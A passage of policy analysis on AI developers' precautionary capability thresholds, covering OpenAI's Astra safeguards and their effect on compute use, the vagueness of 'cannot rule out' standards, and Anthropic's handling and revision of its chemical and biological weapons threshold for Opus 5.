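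Precaution also had drawbacks. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defending computer systems, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. The restrictions had less effect on OpenAI's research as a whole, which suggests that a rule for one model may redirect research without slowing it much. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, models of Astra's class received 59.2% less computing power in the week after 7 August, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

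"Cannot rule out" is also a vague standard, because OpenAI did not say how unlikely the capability would have to be before it considered the matter settled. With a strict enough standard, nobody could rule out anything, and the safeguards would become permanent. Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons comes close to this. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as if it had and applies the corresponding protections. It adds that whether a model has really crossed a threshold matters less when the protections are already in place. That is reasonable for managing the risk, but it gives Anthropic less reason to find out, and readers learn little about what the model can do.

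A developer that can't rule out a capability can still avoid the safeguards by changing the threshold. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects leading developers to do this, or otherwise ignore the result, if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless. He expects them to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the line, but he wants them to honour their thresholds in both cases. Developers answer that they are still learning which abilities matter, and that a badly worded threshold can miss the real danger. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Two months later it judged Opus 5 to be below the revised threshold. To find out whether the revision affected that verdict, readers have to compare Opus 5 with the old wording themselves.
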